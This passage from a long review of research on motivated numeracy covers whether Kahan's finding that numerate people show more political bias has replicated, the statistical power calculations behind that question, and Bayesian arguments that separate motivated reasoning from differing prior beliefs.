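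Kahan's explanation is that low scorers may have misread the dense text when it called climate believers closed-minded, because people seldom hear that said of believers and often hear it said of sceptics, whereas high scorers understood the text and reacted. This is plausible, but Kahan proposed it after seeing the results. It also differs from his and his colleagues' explanation of the handgun results, in which they think skilled people did extra work to escape an unwelcome answer. In this study, skilled people may only have understood whom the paragraph insulted, and less skilled people would have been just as annoyed if they had understood it too.

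The ratings also have no correct answer. Researchers can tell who misread the handgun table, but not whether 2.4 or 3.5 is the right rating for a three-question test of open-mindedness. The experiment can therefore show that reflective people disagreed more in one of the two conditions, but not that they reasoned worse.

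## Has the numeracy result been replicated?

The result has been replicated only in part. Most researchers who have repeated the table experiment found congeniality bias, but most did not find that the bias grows with numeracy. The most informative attempt is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), in which 2,355 Americans read tables on five political topics. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and this advantage was no larger among more numerate people. Several of the other failures to replicate are much weaker evidence, because their samples were too small or their tables too different from the original. The successful replications also have weaknesses.

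### Two findings under one name

How many replications have succeeded depends on which finding one counts. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 people, mostly British, with a table about immigration. Their abstract reports that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect" but found no increase in polarization among numerate participants. They therefore reproduced the congeniality bias but not the increase that Kahan and his co-authors had found remarkable.

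The same loose usage may have affected their list of four earlier successes. Kahan and Peters repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on gun control, health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood ran three studies on firearms regulation, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change. Three years later, Stagnaro and colleagues classified the literature and counted only one success by an independent team, Nurse and Grant's. They listed six failures and three mixed results, and did not mention Washburn and Skitka or Khanna and Sood. Those two teams may have shown the bias more clearly than its growth with numeracy, so the table below leaves them out.

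It includes *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, in which Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found neither pattern, and a small study by Ballarini and Sloman, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, which started the argument about replication.

| Study | Participants | Political topics | Congeniality bias | Growth with numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues (the original) | US, 1,111 adults | Handgun ban | Found | Found |
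| Kahan and Peters | US, 1,596 adults | Handgun ban | Found | Found |
| Ballarini and Sloman | US, 55 students | Gun control, police training, affirmative action | Found | Not found |
| Swedish refugee experiment | Sweden, 1,015 adults | Refugees and crime | Found | Not found |
| Nurse and Grant | Australia, 504 people | Climate change | Found | Found |
| Connor and colleagues | Mostly UK, 746 people | Immigration and radicalization | Found | Not found |
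| Mechanical Turk experiment | US, 1,202 people | Gun control, health insurance, welfare, climate change | Found | Not found |
| Maguire and colleagues | US, 1,500 people | COVID-19 | Not found | Not found |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | US, 2,355 adults | Gun control, health care, immigration, police, taxes | Found | Not found |

The bias is about as dependable as findings in this field get. It appeared with students and national samples, in English and Swedish, and on issues from gun laws to refugees. The bias grew with numeracy in three of the nine studies, two of which had Kahan and Peters among their authors. But a simple count gives a study of 55 students the same weight as one of 2,355 adults, and a null result is weak evidence against an effect that the study was unlikely to detect.

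### How many people a test needs

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. We can roughly calculate the sample size needed to reach that level for the motivated numeracy effect.

Suppose that researchers split their sample at the median numeracy score and give half of each group a congenial table and the other half an uncongenial one, making four cells of *n* people. If about half the people in each cell answer correctly, the variance of each cell's proportion correct is about 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*, or 0.25/*n*. The motivated numeracy effect is one difference between cells minus another, so its variance is the sum of the four cells' variances, 4 × 0.25/*n* = 1/*n*, and its standard error is 1/√*n*.

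A study has 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. For the 20-point growth that Kahan and colleagues estimated, 0.20 = 2.8/√*n*, so √*n* = 14 and *n* = 196 in each of four groups. That is 784 people in the political conditions alone, and anyone shown a skin-cream table would be additional.

Only about 555 people in the original experiment saw a handgun table. With 139 in each cell, the standard error is about 8.5 points, and the power to detect a 20-point growth in congeniality bias is roughly 65%. This simple model implies a margin of error of about 17 points, close to the 16 that the researchers reported. Detecting a 20-point bias requires comparing only two cells, so 196 people in total would be enough. Researchers need four times as many people to detect growth in the bias as to detect a bias of the same size, which explains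 much of why the bias replicates so much more reliably than its growth does.

If the true growth is 10 points, a study needs about 3,100 people to detect it reliably. A study the size of the original would detect it only about one time in five, and its estimate would have to exceed roughly 17 points to be significant. So if the true effect is small, studies of that size that find it will exaggerate it. That would also explain how a 20-point result in 2013 could be followed by a series of failed replications without anyone having made a mistake.

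The figure of 784 depends on the median split, which treats someone who solved no numeracy problems the same as someone who narrowly missed the median. If numeracy is roughly normally distributed, the split discards about a third of the information, and researchers using the full score would need only about 500 people. By that reckoning, the original study had just enough. But the 20-point estimate compares committed partisans who solved three problems with those who solved seven. Samples also include moderates and many people with middling scores, so the average growth across a whole sample is smaller and harder to detect.

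### The dispute over 55 students

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman recruited 76 undergraduates at Brown University. Each student solved nine problems, six on political issues and three on neutral ones, presented as tables, scatterplots or histograms. Nearly everyone got the scatterplots right, and the students had no strong views about taxing coal, so the researchers dropped those problems. They also excluded 21 students who had not seen every kind of problem, which left 55 people and 206 answers.

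The students showed a clear congeniality bias. Among those who had no help interpreting the data, the bias was 25 points for the more numerate and 26 points for the less numerate, so it did not increase significantly with numeracy (*p* = 0.94). The researchers write in the abstract that they "failed to replicate" the motivated numeracy effect, but they acknowledge in the discussion that their sample may have been too small to detect it.

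Kahan objected by email in August 2017, and the exchange appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He complained that the study had too few students, that they varied too little in numeracy and politics, and that readers were already treating it as a failed replication. He asked the researchers to remove the phrase. Sloman at first agreed that they had not failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's, and Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word. But Sloman then stood by the report, arguing that he and Ballarini had more data per person than Kahan did, because each student had done several tasks, and that they had fully expected to find the same pattern. Gelman sided with Kahan on the word "replicate".

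The psychologist Mark Brandt (2017) considered the same question in a guest post on Kahan's blog. He wrote that giving people several problems makes a study better at comparing the problems, but numeracy and politics vary between people, so a study with few people provides little information about them. Only 1% of the sample was conservative and few of the students were bad with numbers, so the study had hardly anyone in the groups that the hypothesis is about. Brandt concluded that we learn "not much" about motivated numeracy from the study, though he thought its data on reducing bias were useful.

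Brandt may slightly understate the value of repeated measurements, since more answers per student make each student's bias easier to estimate. This makes little difference here, because even if all 206 answers had come from different people and concerned political issues, the study would have had 80% power to detect only a growth of about 39 points or more, twice the original estimate.

A commenter on Gelman's post recalled a classic exercise for students. Researcher Jones rejects the null hypothesis with *t*(58) = 2.21 and *p* = 0.03. Smith repeats the study with fewer people, gets *t*(18) = 1.19 and *p* = 0.25, and reports a failure to replicate. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which grow with sample size. Once they are taken into account, the two effects are almost the same size (about 0.58 and 0.56 standard deviations), so Smith has confirmed Jones's result as well as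 such a small study could. Unlike Smith, Ballarini and Sloman got an estimate of the growth that was close to zero, but with so few people that could easily have happened by chance.

Kahan and Peters argued in a reply paper that the student study lacked the power to support its claim, and that a replication should copy the original faithfully with a large enough sample. They also reported that they had successfully replicated the original experiment with 1,596 people. If half of them saw a handgun table, as in the original, the relevant sample was about 800, just above the required 784. But as Connor and colleagues note, a replication by a different laboratory is more persuasive than one by the original researchers.

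A wide range of numeracy matters because if the less numerate half of a sample is already fairly good with numbers, the two halves differ less in skill, and any effect of skill will look smaller. The students solved 6.25 of nine problems on average, while the adults in the original experiment solved 3.7 of nine on a similar test. The complaint about sample size also applies, though less strongly, to the original experiment.

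### The test with 2,355 people

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. They ran it in January 2022 on AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members don't sign themselves up but are drawn at random by the research organization NORC from a list meant to cover American households. Before starting, they asked one of the original authors whether the panel was representative enough, and that author agreed that it was. They also preregistered the study, publishing their plan in advance.

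Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants first gave their own position on the topic and then solved nine numeracy problems. Next they read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, and judged from a table whether the policy had increased or decreased some outcome, such as gun deaths. The table used the same four numbers as the original experiment, and the correct answer was randomized. Nobody saw a skin-cream table, so every participant's answer could be used to compare people whose position fit the correct answer with people whose position did not.

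The researchers used linear regression, in which an estimate of 0.093 means 9.3 percentage points.

| Comparison | Estimate | *P*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage when the answer is congenial | 9.3 points | < 0.001 |
| Gain from numeracy, congenial answer | 11.1 points | < 0.001 |
| Gain from numeracy, uncongenial answer | 11.0 points | < 0.001 |
| Difference between the two gains | 0.2 points | 0.94 |

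Numerate people read the table more accurately, and their advantage was the same whether or not they would have liked the answer. In the original experiment, their advantage was 26.5 points when they would have liked the answer and 7 points when they would not.

With 2,355 people, a calculation like the one above gives nearly 100% power to detect a 20-point growth in bias and 80% power to detect one of about 12 points. The printed confidence interval for the difference between the gains runs from −0.04 to 0.0043. The upper end is presumably a typo for 0.043, since the estimate should lie near the middle. The interval printed for the overall effect of numeracy has an error too, since it doesn't contain its estimate. If the gains refer to one standard deviation of numeracy, as their size suggests, the bias could still grow by up to 9 points between people two standard deviations apart. The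 data are therefore strong evidence against a 20-point effect but are consistent with a small one.

The null result also held for each side separately. The difference between the two gains was 0.6 points for liberal Democrats and −0.1 for conservative Republicans. That difference stayed close to zero when the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy, and the congeniality bias only fell from 9.3 to 8.1 points.

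The gun control results are the closest comparison to the original study, and here numeracy seemed to reduce the bias. Among people below the median in numeracy, a congenial answer raised accuracy by 19 points (*P* = 0.001). Above the median, it raised accuracy by 2 points, which could easily be chance (*P* = 0.81). The science comprehension thesis predicts this pattern.

The gun-control result is weak evidence against Kahan's prediction. Only about 470 people saw the gun-control table, compared with 555 in the original experiment, and the test for whether the bias changed with numeracy was not significant (*P* = 0.089). Taxation leaned towards Kahan's prediction with a similar *P*-value (0.069), and the other three topics showed no clear pattern. Some scatter like this would be expected from five tests of an effect that does not exist.

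Still, the gun-control figures are hard to reconcile with the original. Kahan and colleagues estimated that the bias grew by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. In the 2022 data it shrank by 17 points between the lower and upper halves, with a margin of roughly 18 by the same rough method. Two noisy estimates of the same effect would rarely fall 37 points apart. The comparison is inexact, because Kahan's team compared people at two particular scores, while the 2022 figure compares two halves of the sample. The questions also differed slightly, with one table about crime and the other about gun deaths, and the politics of guns may have changed in the nine years between the studies. But the simplest explanation is that the true growth on this issue is well below 20 points and that both samples missed it by chance, in opposite directions.

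### What the other null results are worth

In December 2016, a Swedish team showed 1,015 participants a table about Norwegian communities that had or had not taken in refugees, and asked whether crime had gone up or down there. The researchers chose Norway hoping that people would use the table and not their impressions of Sweden. Opinions on refugees in Sweden did not follow party lines neatly, so the main analysis compared participants who saw themselves more as Swedes with those who saw themselves more as world citizens. Without those in the middle, the comparison had 797 people, just above the 784 from the power calculation.

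The bias was large and similar on both sides. When the table showed that refugees had increased crime, 69.3% of the nationally oriented participants and 50.5% of the globally oriented ones read it correctly. When it showed a decrease, the figures were 42.1% and 62.1%. But the bias did not grow with numeracy. In the version where crime increased, the advantage of the nationally oriented shrank by 4.3 points with each additional numeracy problem solved (*p* = 0.066). In the other version, numeracy had no detectable effect on the gap. When the researchers included people in the middle and used the full seven-point identity scale, the evidence that numerate people were less biased became stronger (*p* < 0.01). When they divided participants into left and right, the results were similar but less pronounced. Of the studies conducted outside the United States, this one is the strongest evidence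 against the motivated numeracy effect.

The experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, looks even more powerful, with 1,202 participants who each solved six problems, four of them political. More numerate people did better on every kind of problem, and the bias was about the same at every level of numeracy. But the tables lacked the trap Kahan and colleagues had built into theirs, because comparing the two numbers in the top row always led to the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that this was an oversight.

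That matters for Kahan's explanation, which relies on numerate people taking a second look when their first impression is unwelcome. Here, a second look would only have confirmed that impression, so extra skill couldn't help anyone avoid an unwelcome answer. Kahan's account would not predict bias to grow with numeracy in this experiment, so the fact that it didn't is only weak evidence against the account. The bias itself is harder for him to explain, because people rejected unwelcome answers that were correct both at a glance and after calculation, even in versions with easy numbers and the totals filled in. Perhaps some of them answered from what they believed about the policy.

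Connor and colleagues kept the original numbers and the trap in their European study, but ran out of money after recruiting 746 of a planned 1,600 participants. About half of them saw the immigration table, which asked whether a stricter entry policy had reduced or increased radicalization. With about 93 people in each cell, the study had 80% power only to detect a growth of about 29 points or more.

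The researchers made a similar check by simulation. They could reliably detect an effect that explained about 0.8% of the variation in people's answers. The congeniality bias they found explained only 0.4% to 0.5%, so they could reliably detect an increase in bias with numeracy only if it explained more of the variation than the bias itself. Their numeracy test was also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7. People who scored above the average read the table correctly 46% of the time, compared with 40% for people below it. If the test barely distinguishes people who can read the table from those who can't, a study that uses it is unlikely to show that skilled people are more biased, even if they are.

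All their participants had also spent ten minutes looking things up online before they saw the table, because the study was meant to compare ways of encouraging critical thinking. Since everyone did the online task, the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reduced the effect.

Maguire and colleagues collected their data in the last days of October 2020, just before the US presidential election. They wrote tables on face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, which Donald Trump had promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. They expected Republicans to be quicker to see that lockdowns had increased deaths, and Democrats to be quicker to see that a vaccine had side effects, since a vaccine would have come from the Trump administration. But Democrats and Republicans did equally well on all the tables.

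People's beliefs about the virus mattered more than their party. Another table, intended to be neutral, compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with influenza had a dry cough. When the data showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of participants answered correctly, but when the data showed the reverse, 91% answered incorrectly. The public had heard for months that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19, and most participants evidently relied on that.

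This study is nearly useless as a test of the motivated numeracy effect, though it is somewhat informative about prior beliefs. It found no bias that numeracy could enlarge, and more numerate people were no better at reading the tables about COVID-19. Testing whether skilled people use their skill selectively requires a task on which skill makes a difference.

### The positive and the mixed results

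Nurse and Grant's study is the only successful replication by an independent team on Stagnaro and colleagues' list. It used a different issue in a different country, which counts in Kahan's favour because an accident of one sample or of American gun politics would be unlikely to recur there. But the study had only 504 participants. Even if all of them had seen a table about climate change, the power to detect a 20-point growth with a median split would have been only about 60%. Small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it, for the reason given above, and researchers who find nothing in a study of that size are less likely to publish it.

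Persson and four colleagues published *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* in 2021. Later writers disagree about how negative its results were, though none calls it a success. Stagnaro and colleagues call the findings mixed. Maguire and colleagues, a team that includes Persson, say it failed to find evidence for the pattern, and *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* also lists it among the failures.

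Stagnaro and colleagues also put in the mixed group a Swedish experiment with 1,211 participants, some of whom had to answer under time pressure, and a study by Guay and Johnston (2022). Guay and Johnston asked a different question, whether conservatives are more prone than liberals to politically motivated reasoning. They found little evidence that conservatives are, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who reanalysed the study. Stagnaro and colleagues list *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2023), which paid people for accuracy, among the failed replications.

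These studies are less independent of one another than they appear. Four of the nine that Stagnaro and colleagues count as failed or mixed share two co-authors, Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög of Linköping University in Sweden. Those four include the refugee and COVID-19 experiments, which used the same numeracy test and the same skin-cream problem. If something in those materials hides the effect, it would have done so in both experiments. The same caution applies to Kahan and Peters, who replicated their own work. The study by Stagnaro and his co-authors avoids this problem. It reused the original numbers, recruited through a panel that an original author had approved, and had the largest sample on either side of the dispute.

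*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) looked for the effect with a different kind of evidence. It separately measured how far people's judgments were off and whether the errors leaned towards their own attitude. More numerate people made smaller errors, but the lean towards their own attitude did not depend on numeracy. The largest table experiment had the same result. The paper notes that numerate people may use their skill both to judge evidence fairly and to rationalize what they already think, and that circumstances may decide which use prevails. If so, an average effect near zero could hide some people becoming more biased and others less.

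## Does the experiment show motivation, or only different prior beliefs?

The handgun experiment can't show whether people were motivated or only had different prior beliefs. A table that suits a person's politics usually also fits what they already believed about handguns, and people have good reasons to be slower to accept a surprising result than an expected one. Researchers who measured both politics and prior beliefs found that each affected how people judged evidence, but that reasoning skill mainly strengthened the influence of prior beliefs. This is a serious problem for motivated numeracy, but it doesn't refute it, because people may have got their prior beliefs from their political group.

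### How two fair-minded people can still disagree

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. Someone who gives a claim odds of 4 to 1 thinks it four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 80%. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then:

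posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a person's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterwards.

Suppose Anna and Ben read a study that finds that handgun bans reduce crime. Before reading it, Anna gave that claim odds of 4 to 1, and Ben gave it 1 to 4. Both think the study is decent but not conclusive, and give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Anna's odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. Ben's rise to 3 to 4, or 43%, so he still thinks bans probably don't work. They still disagree, but neither is biased, because each moved by the same factor in the direction of the evidence. A second, independent study of the same strength would bring Anna to 36 to 1 and Ben to 9 to 4, and Ben would then think bans probably do work.

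Unbiased people can even end up further apart on average. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study supporting human-caused climate change. All six assign it a likelihood ratio of 3, but Ron and Rose had already read it and updated their beliefs before the experiment, so it should not change their beliefs again.

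| Person | Probability before | Likelihood ratio in the experiment | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donny (Democrat) | 67% | 3 | 86% |
| Dave (Democrat) | 91% | 3 | 97% |
| Daphne (Democrat) | 33% | 3 | 60% |
| Rita (Republican) | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| Ron (Republican) | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Rose (Republican) | 67% | 1 | 67% |

The Democrats' average rises from 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%. The gap grows from 38 to 55 points even though none of the partisans twisted the evidence. So an experiment that only measures beliefs before and after people read something cannot show that they reasoned unfairly.

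### What Kahan counts as motivated reasoning

Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to arrive at the likelihood ratio, and Kahan thinks motivation enters at that step. Someone who only wants the truth would judge a study by its size and methods. People who reason in a politically motivated way give a study more weight when its conclusion fits their group's position and less when it doesn't, which Kahan describes as "adjusting the weight assigned evidence conditional on its identity congruence".

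Kahan distinguishes politically motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which the weight a person gives evidence depends on what they already believe. For example, a man who is sure that humans are not warming the planet might hear that the US National Academy of Sciences disagrees, and conclude that its members know little about climate. The two are hard to tell apart because most people's beliefs match their group's. But Kahan thinks that in politically motivated reasoning, loyalty to the group produces both the prior belief and the skewed weight, so the belief itself does not distort the judgment.

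The two accounts make different predictions if researchers change what the evidence means for a group. Kahan describes an experiment in which people with pro-market values found evidence of global warming more convincing after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People with anti-market values found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter limits. If people had only been defending their prior beliefs about the climate, the reading should have made no difference.

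Kahan's preferred design gives everyone the same evidence and changes only which side it favors. In one experiment, he and two colleagues showed members of the public the credentials of eminent scientists and asked whether each was an expert on a subject such as global warming. Half the participants were led to believe the scientist considered the risk high, and half that he considered it low. People tended to see a scientist as an expert when he held the view common in their own cultural group.

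In another experiment, participants watched a film of a protest. Some thought the protesters opposed abortion, and others thought they were campaigning for gay rights. Viewers with opposing values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians or screamed at them, and viewers with the same values saw different behaviour depending on which protest they thought they were watching.

The handgun table follows the same design, with only the column headings changing between versions. Each participant sees one version, which avoids a weakness Kahan sees in a famous 1979 experiment. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of studies with the same methods but opposite results, and both sides rated the studies that agreed with them as stronger. Because participants had just stated their views, some may have felt they had to defend them. Kahan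 also sorts people by politics or values instead of by their beliefs on the issue, so that he can attribute the results to identity rather than confirmation bias.

### What else changes when the result changes

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that this precaution fails, because reversing a result changes more than whether it suits someone's politics. For a typical conservative, a table showing that a handgun ban cut crime is unwelcome, but it also contradicts what he already believed about handgun bans. If he misreads it, either could be the reason. Sorting participants by party doesn't separate the two, because party and prior belief are correlated. They make the same objection to experiments that attribute a statement to one party or the other.

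This matters because even an unbiased person may let prior beliefs affect how he judges a study. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) point out in *Reasoning about climate change* that when a source contradicts much of what you know, it can be rational to conclude that the source is probably unreliable.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose Carla and Dan both think there is an 80% chance that a study is sound and reports the truth, and a 20% chance that its result is a coin toss. The study reports that handgun bans increase crime. Before reading it, Carla was 90% sure that bans reduce crime, and Dan was 90% sure that they increase it.

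For Carla, the chance that the study is sound and she was wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance that it is worthless and happened to give this result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Since one of these must have happened, she should now be 0.08/0.18, or 44%, sure that the study is sound. For Dan, the two chances are 0.72 and 0.10, so he should be 88% sure that it is sound. They started with the same opinion of the study and followed the same rule, but Dan now trusts it twice as much.

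Carla is right to think less of the study, but she should still move a long way towards its conclusion. The study would give this result 90% of the time if bans increased crime and 10% of the time if they reduced it, so its likelihood ratio is 9 for both readers. Her odds that bans increase crime should go from 1:9 to even. So what people say about a study's quality is a poor guide to how much weight they give it, and such opinions were the main evidence in the experiment with the scientists.

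In Kunda's experiment with the caffeine article, for example, women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) note in *Bayesian or biased?* that these women also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of disease.

The handgun experiment is less open to this objection because participants had to say what the table showed, not whether they believed it. Carla could have read the table correctly and then doubted the study. So prior beliefs would not justify a wrong answer, but they might still explain why someone gave it. A shopper billed $900 for a basket of groceries will check the bill line by line, while one billed the expected $60 will not. If numerate people similarly recheck surprising results, they will correct more of their mistakes on tables that at first seem to contradict their beliefs. That would produce Kahan's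 pattern even if nobody cared about their party.

Something similar happens in tests of logic unrelated to politics. *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation* (Tappin, 2018), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. People who scored low on the cognitive reflection test told valid arguments from invalid ones about equally well whether or not they found the conclusion believable. People who scored high were better at telling them apart when the conclusion contradicted their beliefs.

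### Measuring politics and prior beliefs together

Tappin's thesis includes two repetitions of an experiment that Kahan published in 2013. Kahan's participants judged the cognitive reflection test after reading that people on one side of the climate debate scored higher on it. Tappin and his co-authors asked participants to judge a different test of open-mindedness, which they had not taken themselves. They also asked each participant who was more open-minded, someone who believes that climate change is happening or someone who is sceptical. Participants' answers showed the prior belief that the news about the scores would confirm or contradict.

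The first repetition used 1,200 workers on Mechanical Turk. Politics and this prior belief were correlated at 0.42, so they overlapped only partly. People rated the test more highly when their side did better on it, but this tendency was no stronger among those with high scores on the cognitive reflection test (*p* = 0.74). Prior beliefs influenced high scorers more than low scorers (*p* = 0.025), even when the same model included politics (*p* = 0.035).

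The second experiment used 2,052 people from Lucid, a survey marketplace whose participants resemble the US population more closely. This time, high scorers did divide more along political lines (*p* = 0.004), mostly because of the liberals among them. This broadly supports Kahan's result. High scorers were also more influenced by their prior beliefs. The two experiments suggest that Kahan's pattern is real in some samples, but its cause is unclear.

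Tappin, Pennycook and Rand published a fuller version as *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). Across three studies, political identity affected people's judgments even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. They found no evidence that skill increased this effect, but fairly consistent evidence that it increased the effect of prior beliefs. If they are right, people do reason in line with their politics, as Kahan says, but the part of his theory that concerns skill lacks clear support.

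One weakness is the question about open-mindedness. A liberal who says that climate believers are more open-minded may be stating a belief based on experience, or he may just be praising his own side. If he is praising his own side, the question measures loyalty, and adjusting for it removes some of the identity effect the researchers wanted to isolate.

### Taking away the time to think

Comparing skilled and unskilled people can't show what reasoning itself does, because the two groups also differ in what they know. Bago and colleagues therefore varied how much their participants could think. Americans recruited through Lucid read arguments for and against human-caused climate change and said how much they agreed. Some had unlimited time, while others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while reading.

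If people reason to protect their politics, Republicans and Democrats should disagree more when they have more time to think. They did not in the first study, which had 1,007 participants (*p* = 0.77), or in the second (*p* = 0.79). More time to think did increase disagreement between people who accepted human-caused climate change and people who denied it, whichever party they supported. The table shows how much people's agreement with arguments against climate change rose or fell when they were free to think.

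| Participants | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| All who accepted climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All who denied it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accepted it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who denied it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

In the last two rows, Republicans moved in opposite directions depending on what they believed, so their party alone can't explain the change.

The evidence against an effect of party is less complete than the evidence for an effect of belief. The *p*-values imply margins of error of roughly 7 and 9 points on the estimates for party, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. In the first study, the researchers asked about beliefs only after participants had read the arguments, but asking beforehand in the second study gave much the same result. Extra thinking also made no difference to how people rated arguments for climate change. The researchers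 suspect that participants had heard these arguments before and no longer needed time to judge them. In a further survey of 4,733 people, participants did find these arguments more familiar, and thinking mattered most for the least familiar arguments.

Bago and colleagues accept that their experiments can't distinguish people who are honestly judging an argument by what they know from people who are defending what they already think. They prefer the first explanation because people also rely on prior beliefs in logic puzzles, where they have nothing to defend. That preference is reasonable, but they haven't shown that the explanation is correct. Their results also give little reason to hope that careful thought will end the dispute, since thinking longer made climate deniers agree more with arguments that are wrong.

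### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

Most of these experiments have no standard for how far an unbiased person should have changed his mind, but *Bayesian or biased?* supplies one. Tappin and his co-authors showed 501 Americans on Mechanical Turk 16 political statements from fact-checking websites, half of them favourable to Democrats if true and half favourable to Republicans. One statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. Participants rated the probability that each statement was true, and then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times out of three. Later, they rated each statement again.

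The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule. A TRUE signal is twice as likely for a true statement as for a false one, since 2/3 divided by 1/3 is 2. Someone who began at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, should end at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If she says 80%, her answer is 5 points too high. If people favour their own side, they will update too much after welcome signals and too little after unwelcome ones.

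People with higher scores on a seven-question cognitive reflection test ended up slightly closer to the correct answer. The correlation between score and distance from that answer was −0.20, and it was −0.18 in a second study with 1,004 people. With a measure of distance based on ratios, the correlations were only −0.06 and −0.07. When the researchers repeated the first study without showing the signals, higher scorers were no closer to the calculated answers, which suggests that they made better use of the signals in the main study.

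In the first study's political results, high scorers moved slightly more than low scorers after welcome signals and slightly less after unwelcome ones. High scorers were close to the correct answer on both, while low scorers moved too little after welcome signals and too far after unwelcome ones, as if they were biased against their own party. Without the benchmark, the difference between the groups would look like evidence that skill increases political bias. The researchers suspect that the odd pattern among low scorers was partly noise, since someone who starts by rating a welcome statement 85% likely to be true has more room to err downward than upward.

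In the second study, the researchers told participants only that the signals were right more often than not, asked them to estimate how often, and calculated each person's correct answer from that estimate. This makes the study a weaker test of Kahan's theory, because he thinks motivation affects the weight people give to evidence. If politics distorted a person's estimate of the signals' reliability, the correct answer calculated from it would contain the same distortion. The first study avoids this problem because the researchers fixed the likelihood ratio in advance, at 2 for a TRUE signal and 1/2 for a FALSE one.

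Both studies also differ from the disputes that Kahan writes about. Few people's standing among their friends depends on the unemployment rate, and Tappin and colleagues accept that issues such as gun control might give a different result. A skilled partisan also has less room to reinterpret a one-word signal than a complicated table or a long argument. Kahan would object to the participants too, since he argued in 2016 that workers on Mechanical Turk are unsuitable for research on this question because they lean left, take part in hundreds of studies, and include conservatives who may be unlike most conservatives. Tappin and colleagues cite research suggesting that experiments on such workers usually give results similar to those on national samples.

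### Where do the prior beliefs come from?

The best reply on Kahan's behalf is that prior beliefs may be part of partisanship's effect rather than an alternative explanation for it. For example, a Republican might doubt climate change only because his friends do, and therefore distrust a new study about it. If researchers adjust for his doubts, they also remove his group's influence. Adjusting for trust in Fox News in a survey can do the same. Bago and colleagues accept that partisanship may shape prior beliefs, through the news people choose or through earlier motivated reasoning.

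Party membership could shape people's prior beliefs, but people could also join the party that agrees with them, or upbringing could shape both. Measuring prior beliefs just before an experiment doesn't show which of these happened, so finding that prior beliefs matter is compatible with either explanation, motivation or different priors.

Adjusting for prior beliefs can also remove too little of their effect. Stagnaro and colleagues still found a congeniality bias of 8.1 points after adjusting. That bias may come from motivation or from other beliefs the researchers didn't ask about, such as how far one can trust the police or government statistics.

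Ideally, researchers would change people's politics without changing their beliefs, or the reverse, but they can't assign people to a party at random. Kahan's experiments on unfamiliar subjects come closer. People who knew nothing about nanotechnology divided along cultural lines after reading about its risks, although they had no specific beliefs to defend. But they could have relied on general beliefs they presumably had about industry and new technology. Prior beliefs could also explain the result of the geoengineering experiment. A sceptic who suspects that scientists exaggerate global warming to justify regulation has less reason for suspicion when they propose geoengineering instead.

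Ditto and colleagues called this problem an "empirical catch-22", a phrase that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre repeat in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*. Even a perfect replication of the handgun experiment would not solve it, because the ambiguity comes from the design.

The two accounts do differ about what happens over many years. People who, like Anna and Ben, give evidence the same weight should eventually agree if they keep seeing the same good studies. Kahan predicts that motivated reasoners will not agree, however much valid evidence they see, unless they come to have less to lose by changing their minds. Bago and colleagues think that accurate information could gradually shift people's beliefs, and that thinking harder would then help them resist misinformation. Testing these predictions would mean following people for years while they also take in a lot of information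 that the researchers do not control.

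## Do skilled people argue better for their side, or check answers selectively?

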